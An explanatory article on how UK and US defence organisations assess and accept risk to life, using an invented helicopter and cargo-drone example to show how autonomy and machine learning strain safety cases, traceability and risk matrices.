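# Risk to life from autonomous systems in defence and national infrastructure

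## What risk to life means and how conventional defence systems are cleared for use

"Risk to life" is the UK Ministry of Defence's term for a credible, reasonably foreseeable risk that an activity will kill someone. Armed forces take such risks in training as well as in war. Before they put a new aircraft, vehicle or weapon into operational service, somebody has to judge who it might kill, how likely that is, and whether the risk is worth taking. The operators of railways, power grids and water supplies make similar judgements about their own equipment. The methods they use were developed for machines with people at the controls. An autonomous system chooses its actions in situations that its designers did not individually list, and it is still unclear how far those methods apply to it.

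In an invented example, a helicopter with a crew of two supplies a military base beside a public road, landing 500 times a year. The proposed replacement is an uncrewed multirotor cargo aircraft that picks its own landing sites. With nobody aboard, a crash could not kill a crew, but it could still kill a soldier unloading crates or a driver on the road. Whoever approves the change needs to know whether it makes people safer or only moves the danger from one group to another.

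### Manual, automatic, automated and autonomous

Writers often use these words loosely, "automatic" and "automated" above all. A fire alarm shows what separates them.

With a manual alarm, a person both detects the smoke and rings the bell. An automatic alarm has a detector that sounds the bell whenever smoke passes a set density. It has one trigger and one response, so burnt toast sets it off as readily as a burning mattress. An automated alarm follows a longer sequence that its designers wrote out beforehand, and an engineer could list every branch, even if there were hundreds. For example, if two detectors report smoke, the alarm closes the fire doors, sends the lifts to the ground floor and calls the fire brigade. If only one does, it alerts the caretaker and waits three minutes.

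An autonomous fire alarm would use cameras and heat sensors to work out what was burning and where people were, then choose which staircase to send them down. The furniture, the crowd and the fire differ every time, so its designers could not specify the right staircase for every case in advance. They would give it a goal and a way of choosing.

Making the alarm autonomous also changes how it can kill someone. An automatic alarm fails because a battery dies or a sensor clogs with dust, and an engineer can measure how often that happens. An autonomous alarm could send two hundred people towards the smoke even when every component is working. In the invented case, the helicopter is largely a manual system with some automatic and automated aids, such as stabilisation. The cargo aircraft is autonomous in at least one respect, because it chooses where to land.

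### Hazard, harm and risk

The Ministry of Defence's *Management of health and safety in defence*, a glossary updated in January 2026, gives everyday definitions of harm, hazard and risk. Harm is any adverse effect on a person, the environment or property. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, which for an engineered system means a condition or behaviour. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after all control measures are in place. A worn gearbox in the helicopter is a hazard, the pilot's death is a harm, and the risk is the chance that the gearbox leads to the death, combined with the severity of that outcome.

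The same glossary reserves the term "risk to life" for activities whose outcome "has a high probability of resulting in a fatality". Read literally, that would exclude nearly all peacetime flying, where a fatal crash on any given day is very improbable. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying, put out a draft of its *MAA Master Glossary* for consultation in June 2026. The draft drops the requirement of high probability and refers to the likelihood that a hazard or event could cause death. According to the Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*, an explanatory article of February 2019, the Ministry must name individuals who answer for any risk to life that is "credible and reasonably foreseeable".

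Military aviation also divides the people at risk into three groups under *RA 1210*, the Military Aviation Authority's regulation on owning and managing risk to life. First parties are the aircraft's crew. Second parties are others working on the activity, such as ground crew and passengers on duty. Third parties are everyone else, including the public. The remote pilot of an uncrewed aircraft is a second party, so the cargo aircraft at the invented base would have no first parties.

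### Why a risk can be ALARP and still not tolerable

In UK law, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees, and anyone else their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable", so they need not remove every risk. The Court of Appeal had already explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The person responsible must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may decline a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) when every remaining measure would require a grossly disproportionate sacrifice.

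Some made-up figures show how the test works. Suppose the helicopter has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a driver on the road, and that moving the landing pad 300 metres would cut this to 1 in 10,000. The move would prevent 0.0009 deaths a year, or 0.018 over twenty years. If the assessor values preventing a death at £2 million, the safety benefit is £36,000. A new pad would cost £60,000, less than twice the benefit, so the duty holder would struggle to justify refusing it. Roofing over the road might achieve the same reduction for £4 million, about 111 times the benefit, so the duty holder may decline to do it.

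The Military Aviation Authority wants the balance weighted towards safety, with a larger disproportion factor for larger risks, but gives no number for the factor. It also forbids risk owners to base an ALARP decision on cost-benefit analysis alone. They may instead argue that they followed recognised good practice, which the regulator treats as a minimum, or rely on the judgement of qualified people using the best available evidence. After an accident, only a court can decide whether the argument was valid.

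Tolerability is a separate judgement. A risk is tolerable if it is worth accepting for a stated benefit and someone is properly controlling it. The Ministry of Defence's current policy on risk assessments, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), warns that a risk may still be high after it has been reduced to ALARP. Someone then has to decide whether the activity should go ahead.

A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still not be tolerable. Suppose a helicopter is due to fly from a base at night in fog. The crew have briefed, the pad lights are on, soldiers have closed the road, and no better helicopter is available. Nobody can reasonably do more, so the risk is ALARP, but the flight still has a 1 in 50 chance of killing the crew. If the cargo is office furniture, that risk is not tolerable and the flight waits for morning. If the cargo is blood for a dying soldier, the person who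 owns the risk might accept it because the benefit is greater. A risk can also be tolerable but not ALARP, for example when it is tiny and everyone would accept it, but a £10 bracket would remove it.

The Ministry of Defence presents tolerability as a scale with two boundaries. Only exceptional circumstances, such as combat or saving a life, can justify a risk above the upper boundary. People may take a risk between the boundaries for a sufficient benefit once they have reduced it. A risk below the lower boundary is so small that nobody needs to demonstrate in detail that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The boundaries shift with circumstances, so a risk that is tolerable in war may not be in peace. The policy slightly blurs the distinction between tolerable and ALARP, because under most circumstances it counts a risk as tolerable when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate,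 which is also the ALARP test. The two judgements usually coincide for ordinary workplace risks, but they differ at the top of the scale, where military flying often falls.

### The Nimrod crash

The present British system is largely a response to one accident. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a four-engined reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The fire started when fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe, and enemy action played no part. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, called the accident the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War.

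Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent review, found that the Nimrod's safety case should already have identified the danger. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the Nimrod's, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The review's executive summary is reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It says the safety case failed because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after thirty years of successful flying, and so treated compiling it as a paperwork exercise.

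That finding matters for any system that comes with a good record and extensive documentation. Thirty years of flying had not revealed this combination of leak and hot pipe, nor was it identified in the document meant to find it.

Haddon-Cave reported in October 2009. In a speech transcript published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he counts 84 recommendations, almost all of which the government accepted and many of which were about clarifying responsibility and simplifying process. The Military Aviation Authority began implementing them. The review influenced two features that now dominate British practice: a named person owns each risk, and the safety case has to contain an actual argument.

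### Duty holders

A duty holder is a named officer or official who is personally accountable for a risk to life. There are three levels. The senior duty holder is the most senior leader of a defence organisation, whom the Secretary of State for Defence appoints by letter and who has a right of access to the Secretary of State. Operating duty holders rank below the senior duty holder, and delivery duty holders, who are closest to the activity, rank below them. Each must formally accept the appointment and be able to show that they can manage the risks in their area. Under the Military Aviation Authority's draft glossary, a senior duty holder has the authority to stop an activity if they consider that its risk cannot be made both ALARP and tolerable.

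A duty holder may delegate the day-to-day management of a risk to somebody better placed to deal with it, but remains accountable for that risk. The Military Aviation Authority also expects an incoming duty holder to review every existing credible risk to life, in case their predecessor's assessments were too optimistic. Where a contractor does the flying, an "accountable manager (military flying)" owns all the operating risks in place of the three levels of duty holder.

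If a duty holder thinks a risk might raise "societal concern", for instance because one accident could kill many people or provoke a political reaction, the senior duty holder must take responsibility for it and inform the Secretary of State before accepting it. This rule applies regardless of how the risk scores for likelihood and severity. It might well cover a helicopter base beside a busy road.

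### "Safe to operate" and "operated safely"

The Ministry of Defence requires a safety case when a system is too complex, novel, large or risky for a single risk assessment to show that its risks are under control, but not for routine, simple work. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1020*, on duty holders' roles, specifies that the operating duty holder owns the safety case for aircraft. The senior and delivery duty holders own their contributions to it.

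In its 2019 article, the Military Aviation Authority set out the contents of a good safety case in a deliberate order. The operating context comes first, because nobody can argue that an aircraft is safe without knowing where and how people will fly it. The argument comes next, followed by the evidence from analysis, tests, simulation and observation. The regulator had too often found teams gathering evidence without explaining how it supported the claim of safety. It also warned against the "apologetic safety case", which a team starts after the design is final and which makes the best of whatever evidence exists. Since the revision announced in the article, teams have had to begin the safety case at the concept stage and maintain it throughout the aircraft's life.

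The argument rests on two claims, that the aircraft is "safe to operate" and that it is "operated safely". The first is about equipment. The helicopter's gearbox must last as long as its makers calculated, and its fuel pipes must not run beside hot metal. The second is about people, such as whether the crew have practised night landings recently, whether the ground party stands clear of the rotor, and whether the commander cancels flights in fog. Both claims must hold, because a superb crew cannot land safely once the gearbox has seized, and an exhausted crew makes even a flawless helicopter dangerous. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024), the predecessor of its current policy, used nearly the same pair of phrases for all the Ministry's activities. For autonomous machines, some researchers have proposed a third claim, "safe to operate itself safely".

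In aviation, the process ends in a "release to service", a document issued on behalf of the senior duty holder that authorises service use within set limits and in defined configurations. For the helicopter, it might specify the maximum load, the strongest permissible crosswind and the equipment that must work before take-off. Under the Military Aviation Authority's draft glossary, the release authority can also consider clearances with limited evidence where an operational need is pressing or the evidence is still immature. Duty holders can therefore legitimately field equipment before the evidence is complete, as long as they know they are doing so.

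### The hazard risk matrix

Military aviation uses a grid of severity against likelihood to decide which duty holder should own a risk. The grid is four by four because the Nimrod Review recommended a grid no larger than that, and the regulator wanted to encourage intelligent assessment over prescriptive numerical scoring. The definitions below come from Issue 9 of the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1210*. The update log for RA 1210 dates Issue 10 to 4 June 2026. The Authority's *Notice of Authorized Amendment* classes Issue 10 as a minor change that replaces the term "Defence Aviation" with "Defence Air Environment", and it announces no change to the categories, the grid or the owners.

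Assessors judge severity by the worst credible outcome of a single hazard.

| Severity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Three or more deaths among Ministry of Defence staff or contractors engaged in the activity, or one death of a member of the public |
| Critical | One or two deaths among staff or contractors engaged in the activity, or a large number of specified (serious) injuries |
| Major | Specified injuries to any person, or a large number of reportable injuries |
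| Minor | Reportable injuries to any person, meaning more than seven days off normal work |

Under the regulation, one driver's death on the road therefore counts as much as three soldiers' deaths on the pad. The regulation gives no reason, but an obvious one is that the soldiers are taking part in the activity and the driver is only passing by.

Likelihood depends on calendar time. The right-hand column converts it for a base with 500 landings a year, assuming landings are the only source of the risk.

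| Likelihood | Definition | At 500 landings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely at least several times a year | Several or more in every 500 landings |
| Occasional | Likely one or more times a year | At least 1 in 500 landings |
| Remote | Likely one or more times in 10 years | At least 1 in 5,000 landings |
| Improbable | Unlikely in 10 years | Rarer than about 1 in 5,000 landings |

The two judgements together give the class of the risk.

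| | Minor | Major | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| **Occasional** | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| **Remote** | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| **Improbable** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A senior duty holder owns very high risks, an operating duty holder owns high and medium ones, and a delivery duty holder owns low ones.

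Suppose a gearbox failure on approach would bring the helicopter down inside the base and kill both crew, and that such a crash is expected about once in ten years, based on past records. Two deaths among staff are "critical" and once in ten years is "remote", so the risk is medium and an operating duty holder owns it. If the helicopter also carries a passenger on duty, three people could die, which raises the severity to "catastrophic" and the class to high, but the owner stays the same. A crash onto the road is a separate risk. The death of one driver would make it catastrophic, so it is a medium risk even if its likelihood is "improbable".

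None of this shows that the risk is ALARP or tolerable, as the regulation states explicitly. The grid is used to identify who has to make the decision, and doesn't account for further measures that could be taken or the benefit of the flight. The operating duty holder who receives the medium helicopter risk may find that nobody has asked the price of a better gearbox sensor, in which case the risk is not yet ALARP. A very high risk could be both ALARP and tolerable during a war. *Safety Risk Matrices*, the Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment buyers, likewise describes one use of the tool as choosing the level of management that should review and accept each issue, so that senior people see the main risks without being overwhelmed by minor ones.

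The grid is coarse. Its "improbable" band covers both a fatal crash every fifteen years and one every million years. The bands are defined by calendar time, so doubling the number of landings can push a risk into a higher row even if each landing is as safe as before. The grid also rates each risk separately. Ten different hazards, each fatal to the crew about once in ten years, would all appear as medium, even though together they would cause roughly one fatal crash a year. The Military Aviation Authority therefore expects duty holders to understand their overall exposure to risk as well as each individual risk.

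The same harm can also be labelled differently on different grids. For its organisation-wide reporting, the Ministry of Defence recommends a five-by-five grid in which several deaths are "critical" and one is "severe", with no separate rule for the public. The deaths of the helicopter's two crew count as "critical" on both grids, but the driver's death is in the top category in aviation and the second-highest in the Ministry's general scheme.

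### The American standard

The US armed services have no duty holders in the British sense. They work from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a standard method for identifying hazards, classifying their risks and reducing them across the life of a system. It has four severity categories. A mishap is "catastrophic" if it causes the death of any one person, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability or injuries that put at least three people in hospital, "marginal" covers lost working days, and "negligible" covers anything less. RA 1210, by contrast, covers damage to property and the environment only if it hurts someone.

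The American scheme grades probability as "frequent", "probable", "occasional", "remote", "improbable" or "eliminated", and its verbal definitions refer to the life of an item, while the British ones refer to years. Severity and probability together make a risk high, serious, medium or low. Under this scheme, the two deaths in the helicopter example count as catastrophic. If the crash is likely once in ten years and the helicopter is to serve for twenty-five, its probability is at least "occasional", defined as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". A catastrophic severity and an occasional probability make the risk high, the top American class, while the British grid rates the same risk medium. The labels alone therefore don't show whether a "high" American system is more dangerous than a "medium" British one.

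For reducing risks, the standard sets an order of preference:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design.
2. Alter the design to make the harm less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered safety features or devices.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

At the base, the planners could eliminate landings beside the road by putting the pad elsewhere. If that isn't possible, their options, in order of preference, might be a second engine, a device that keeps the helicopter out of the airspace above the road, a cockpit alarm and, as a last resort, a paragraph in the crew's manual. The British Ministry of Defence's glossary gives a similar hierarchy: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls, protective equipment. In both, measures that depend on people remembering to do something come near the bottom.

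American programmes should reduce a risk that they cannot eliminate to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. This is less demanding than the British rule, under which the risk owner must show gross disproportion before rejecting a measure. Responsibility for accepting risk also differs, lying mainly with the people who buy the system in the US and with those who command its use in Britain. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, a separate Pentagon instruction defines who may accept which risks. Under its long-standing scheme, the service's acquisition executive accepts high risks, an executive responsible for a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. A representative of the users must agree to the acceptance of high and serious risks.

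In September 2021 the Pentagon chartered a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace it with a civilian one. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a set of slides by two Pentagon officials, reported that a technical team had found 62 gaps and that the Air Force would prepare a version 882F if the working group recommended it and a higher council approved. The only amendment the slides reported was Change 1, of September 2023, which dealt with harm to civilians. In 2025 the Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page still named 882E as the standard and listed the working group as updating it, and no 882F appears to have followed. The same page calls it "imperative" to develop system safety engineering further as autonomous systems, artificial intelligence and software multiply.

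### What both systems take for granted

The British and American methods differ, but both assume that someone can specify what a machine is supposed to do and can therefore work out how it might do something else. The helicopter climbs when the pilot raises one lever and turns when the pilot presses a pedal. An engineer can take each function in turn and ask what would happen if it failed, operated late or operated without a command. The hazard list used in either grid depends on this exercise.

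Assessors can also estimate how often failures occur. To call the gearbox failure "remote", they need a rate, or at least a defensible guess at one, from accident records, fatigue tests or the hours that similar aircraft have flown. The Military Aviation Authority concedes that the result is an uncertain estimate. The uncertainty is manageable for a gearbox because new gearboxes wear out in much the same way as earlier ones.

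Both systems rank training low among safety measures but depend heavily on it, because operators have to deal with any hazard missing from the hazard list. For example, the pilot might see on final approach that a car has broken down on the verge and a child has climbed through the fence to look at the helicopter. Although this hazard was not listed, the pilot breaks off the landing and goes round again. No accident occurs, so the flight is recorded as safe in the data used for the next likelihood estimate. In the cargo aircraft, the software would have to detect the child and break off the landing, and the aircraft's safety case would need evidence that it does.

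## Conceptual studies and interviews on how autonomy changes the risk

Several researchers and officials argue that autonomy changes the risk to life in ways that existing methods do not cover. A helicopter's safety case, for example, rests on the claims that it is "safe to operate" and that it is "operated safely". In a scenario set at a fictional base, a cargo aircraft has no pilot on board for an instructor to examine. The evidence for the argument is mostly reasoning, interviews and policy analysis, with very few accident counts.

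### Judgement moves into the machine

Peter Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer who specialises in mine disposal, has studied the problem for a doctorate at Cranfield University. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) explains it using the example of a handgun. The gun has certificates for its design, calibration and maintenance, and the soldier has learned when to pull the trigger. If the weapon's software decides when to fire, its design and its operation overlap, and neither the gun's certificates nor the soldier's training covers the overlap.

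*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a 2024 conference paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, explains why the existing authorities cannot simply extend their work. Equipment authorities grade safety-related software by "integrity level", which sets how rigorously developers must build and check it. The Cranfield team argues that this doesn't work for machine learning, because its decisions are too unpredictable. Training authorities know how to teach and examine people but have no expertise in checking the data a machine has learned from. For the cargo aircraft, an engineer could certify the motors and cameras and an instructor could certify the remote pilot, but neither would have grounds to certify that the aircraft will recognise a crouching child and reject the landing site.

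Part of this gap is organisational. The Ministry of Defence could put data scientists in the equipment authority, write a requirement such as "never land within 15 metres of a person", and test the aircraft against it. That might be enough for the narrow task of choosing a clear patch of ground, and narrower tasks are more like ordinary equipment questions. But a pilot also notices that a soldier is waving the aircraft away, or that smoke is hiding the traffic, and nobody can write a requirement for every such case. When a task needs this open-ended judgement, autonomy poses a different kind of problem, because no existing certificate covers such judgement.

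In a harsher example from the conference paper, a warship's control system detects a fire in a machinery space and estimates that the engineers inside can neither put it out nor escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and releases a gas that displaces the oxygen, which kills the engineers but saves the ship. A human chief engineer might have done the same, and might have had to justify it in court. In the British system, a duty holder would still be accountable for the deaths, even though no person had made the decision.

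Regulators outside defence have reached a compatible view. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) summarises a September 2024 workshop in Manchester, where representatives of six regulatory and assurance bodies discussed robots that inspect hazardous sites. One conclusion was that such robots need tailored assurance, with evidence from simulation, physical tests and real-world use.

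### Twenty interviews

The Cranfield team interviewed 20 people from the Ministry of Defence and industry. The participants had detailed knowledge of naval systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Seawolf, an anti-aircraft missile, but most confused automated systems with autonomous ones. Spayne and colleagues partly blame the many published scales of autonomy. One of these scales, from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, mainly distinguishes between forms of remote control.

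A duty holder who mistakes an autonomous aircraft for an automated one may accept tests of twenty listed situations as if they covered everything the aircraft could do, which could be dangerous. The opposite mistake may lead them to pay for elaborate assurance that a simple machine does not need. The interviews also identified developers of autonomous ships and cars who had assumed that nobody would ever need manual control. They left out controls and life support, and later had to refit the vehicles or abandon trials. All the participants thought that the level of autonomy should be adjustable.

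A sample of 20 can show that some well-informed people make the mistake, but not how common it is. The paper gives no count for "the majority", so it could be as few as 11. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 32% to 77%, and the researchers sought out these stakeholders rather than choosing them at random. Interviews also cannot show how often autonomous systems kill people.

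Some of the "confusion" may be disagreement about what "autonomous" means. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the most widely used definition, which the Pentagon shares, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Missile interceptors, some decades-old missiles, and even landmines qualify. A participant who called Phalanx autonomous would therefore have been wrong by Cranfield's definition but arguably right by the Pentagon's. For a safety case, stating what the machine decides, and in which conditions, is more useful than arguing over the label.

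### "Safe to operate itself safely"

The Cranfield team proposes filling the gap with a third claim, that the system is "safe to operate itself safely". The existing two claims would still be needed, because an autonomous aircraft still has rotors that can break and ground staff who need training. Assessors would examine eight layers, from individual calculations up to effects on society. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the cargo aircraft.

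| Layer | What assessors examine | At the invented base |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Individual calculations, where reasonably practicable | How the software turns camera images into "clear ground" |
| Architecture | Hardware and conventional software | Processors, radio link, battery controls |
| Platform | The system's boundary, its operators and ordinary equipment risks | Rotors, cargo hook, rules for the ground party |
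| System of systems | Other machines and people it may meet | Lorries, visiting helicopters |
| Operating environment | Local conditions and live data about them | The road, the fence, fog |
| Data | Training data, validation data and simulators | Pictures of the site at night and in snow |
| Deployment | Live monitoring of operations | Abandoned landings and near misses |
| Real-world impact | Social, political and economic effects | Whether residents accept the flights |

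The organisation would work in six steps: prepare for the system, map its requirements and surroundings, assess the risks, decide whether to continue, monitor the system in service, and plan its disposal. Assessors would consider every layer at every step, which makes 48 combinations for one aircraft. The system would enter service with interim accreditation and gain full accreditation only after long and consistently safe use. Accreditation could be withdrawn at any time. What operators learned in service would feed back into the mapping step.

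Deciding whether to continue may be the most useful step, because it includes asking whether the system has to be autonomous at all. At the invented base, a marked pad with a homing beacon would mean the aircraft no longer had to choose a landing site, only judge whether the pad was clear. The Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) similarly tells teams to record why they chose AI over existing technology wherever the AI carries a major risk.

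The model has no pass mark for deciding whether people are safe enough, so two assessors could look at the same 500 landings and disagree about whether the aircraft should get full accreditation. Drivers on the road would meanwhile be exposed to an aircraft with only interim approval. Spayne and colleagues accept that full assurance is unattainable, because nobody can know how the system will respond to every new situation. In 2024 they judged that routinely buying autonomous systems for widespread use was not yet viable.

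Nobody appears to have published a validation of the model. According to the project's web page, Cranfield University's *Bridging the assurance gap where human and machine certifications overlap*, the team refined the model using the 20 interviews and was testing it in workshops before final publication. The page gives June 2026 as the project's end date but no workshop results. In May 2026, the publication list on Cranfield's *Contact Peter Spayne* page had nothing later than the 2025 article. The interviews can't serve as an independent test of the model because they helped to shape it.

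### Requirements that nobody can trace

Conventional safety-critical software is written from a chain of requirements. For the cargo aircraft, the first, system-level requirement might be that the aircraft must not land on anyone. A high-level software requirement would define what the software has to do, such as detect any person within 15 metres of the landing point. A low-level requirement would define how, for instance by flagging every warm patch larger than a football in the thermal image. A programmer turns that into a few lines of code and a tester checks them. An auditor can trace the chain from the requirement to the code, or from a suspicious line of code back to the reason for it.

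Machine learning usually breaks the chain at the low-level requirement. Developers show a neural network thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts perhaps millions of numbers until the network's answers match the labels. No single number stands for "child". If the network misses a child in a yellow raincoat, an auditor can't point to a faulty line of code, and can't prove from the numbers that the network will detect the next child. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this increases risk and makes it difficult to ensure the software meets the system's requirements.

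Where the chain breaks, the Ministry requires developers to show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. They have to keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification. The data should also be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance matters because an average can hide failures on rare cases. If children appear in one picture in 10,000, a network that never detects a child can still be right 99.99% of the time. Retraining can also cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one, so testers have to check the old behaviour as well as the new after an update.

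This differs in kind from conventional software, because a statistical argument replaces a line-by-line check. The difference comes from learning rather than autonomy. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that autonomous systems need not use AI and that AI systems need not be autonomous. The cargo aircraft could choose landing sites using hand-written rules for scoring the ground, which an auditor could trace in full, while the crewed helicopter could have a warning light that depends on a neural network. Traceability does not guarantee safety, because an auditor could confirm that the code meets the 15-metre requirement without learning that the rotors can throw gravel 30 metres.

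Systems that continue to learn in service are the hardest to test. Lundgren and Wood think that such weapons almost certainly cannot be tested as armed forces need before fielding them, because the software may change after testers have approved it. The Ministry does not ban such learning, but it requires processes to keep the system's behaviour acceptable as it changes. It also forbids using AI where the uncertainty in the assurance itself presents too much risk. The cover note to its policy calls the document in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

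### Dogs, soldiers and misdirected missiles

Nathan Wood, a philosopher who studies military ethics, thinks critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that no weapon meets. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that reliability always depends on the user and the setting. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, but less often if the marine using it keeps clearing out the sand. A dog may be predictable to its owner but not to a stranger. Nobody can inspect the reasoning of a combat dog or a soldier, yet both can be highly reliable. Wood therefore thinks people using autonomous weapons should be compared with people using ordinary ones.

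Conventional weapons also hit the wrong targets. An anti-radiation missile is meant to destroy enemy radar, but it homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where both are present, it may destroy the civilian transmitter while working exactly as designed. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the user. Spayne and colleagues concede a related point when they compare the unpredictability of AI to that of humans.

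These examples show that neither opacity nor misidentification is new, so autonomy changes both only in degree. They are less persuasive about the evidence available for predicting what a system will do. A commander can predict how a new pilot will behave because thousands of earlier pilots had similar eyes, similar training and the same wish to survive. A pilot who recognises a child in a blue coat will also recognise one in a yellow coat, but a neural network may not, and its successes with blue coats may give no warning of the failure. Wood's marine can see the sand in the rifle, but the ground party at the base can't see which colours are missing from the training data. Wood also suggests that the designer of a complex machine can say precisely what it will do, but that is much less true of learned software, for the same reasons that it is hard to trace.

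Wood's point about users implies that a system's safety record depends partly on the people who work with it. Suppose the cargo aircraft has landed safely for a year at a base where an experienced ground party always clears the pad. Because the ground party contributed to those safe landings, the record is much weaker evidence that the aircraft will land safely at a base where the ground party is new.

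### Deaths with nothing broken

A system can also kill someone while all its parts are working. UNIDIR adopts a Pentagon definition of failure that includes jamming, decoys, enemy deception and unanticipated situations alongside malfunctions and coding errors. A system that has failed in this sense may keep operating, but very differently from how its designers intended.

The likelihood of such an accident depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. Suppose that a soldier is crouching behind a crate on the pad in 1 of every 1,000 landings, and that the cargo aircraft's software misses the soldier half the time. With 500 landings a year, the aircraft would make a dangerous approach about once every four years. If the base then switched to taller crates, which hid somebody in 1 of every 50 landings, the aircraft would make five dangerous approaches a year, twenty times as many. The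 aircraft would not have changed, and a maintenance inspection would find nothing wrong. The risk can rise in the same way when a military buyer takes a civilian aircraft into service, because its developers may never have tested it against jamming.

A helicopter crew would also miss more people behind taller crates, and crews have flown many mechanically sound aircraft into hillsides. The difference is again one of degree, but it changes which part of a safety case covers the danger. Investigators would attribute the helicopter crew's mistake to human error, and the safety case would deal with it under "operated safely". In the cargo aircraft, the same mistake is a property of the equipment, but one that component failure rates would not measure.

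UNIDIR also warns about accidents caused by interactions between a system's parts. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that a change in one part immediately affects another, with no slack to absorb it. Operators may notice the interaction too late or not at all. UNIDIR's examples include the Chernobyl meltdown, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster. None of them involved an autonomous system in the modern sense, so although they show that careful design can fail in complex technology, they aren't evidence that autonomy makes such failures more frequent. UNIDIR argues that at least some autonomous weapons would probably be both complex and tightly coupled, or would operate inside larger systems that are.

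### Identical copies

Cargo aircraft that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose that ten bases get their first heavy snow of the year on the same morning, and that each base's pilot has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking the snow-covered road for the landing pad. If the pilots' mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more land on the road is about 1 in 230, and the chance that all ten do is negligible. If ten copies of one program fly the aircraft instead, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the program mistakes snow-covered roads for landing pads, then there is a 1 in 100 chance that all ten aircraft land on roads.

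The average number of mistaken landings is one-tenth in both cases, but the copies all make their mistakes on the same morning. Using copies also makes backups less useful. If a second pilot checks the first and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a mistake going uncaught falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A second copy of the same program adds no protection, because it gives the same wrong answer when given the same picture.

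Conventional equipment has shared faults too. One bad batch of metal can weaken every gearbox in a fleet, and pilots who attended the same course may share a bad habit. But gearboxes wear at different rates, so the first failure usually gives engineers time to ground the rest. They would not have that time if ten aircraft running the same program met the same snow on the same morning. Copying also has an advantage, since one corrected version can repair the whole fleet, while ten pilots would each need retraining. The difference from conventional equipment is one of degree, but it could be large. Duty holders could easily miss it if each looked only at the risk from their own base's aircraft.

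### Who is exposed

Replacing the helicopter with the cargo aircraft removes two crew from danger on every flight, but it can raise the official risk class. This is because military aviation's risk grid classes one public death as "catastrophic" and the deaths of two crew as only "critical". The figures below are invented.

| Event | Expected frequency | Class of risk | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
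| Helicopter crashes inside the base, killing both crew | Once in 10 years | Medium | 0.2 |
| Cargo aircraft crashes on the road, killing one driver | Once in 10 years | High | 0.1 |
| Cargo aircraft crashes on the road, killing one driver | Once in 100 years | Medium | 0.01 |

In the second row, the class rises from medium to high while the average number of deaths halves. A duty holder can defend giving bystanders this extra weight, but the higher class does not mean that more people are expected to die. The Ministry of Defence's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)* (aviation regulation RA 1210, 2024 issue) advises duty holders, in a footnote to its severity scale, to know the full range of outcomes as well as the worst credible one.

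The comparison also depends on likelihood, because the risk class rises only if the cargo aircraft kills a driver about as often as the helicopter would have killed its crew. If both crash once in ten years and only one crash in ten reaches the road, a driver is killed once in a century and the risk stays medium. The helicopter already posed the same danger to drivers, listed separately in the risk register, and removing the crew leaves that danger as the worst outcome.

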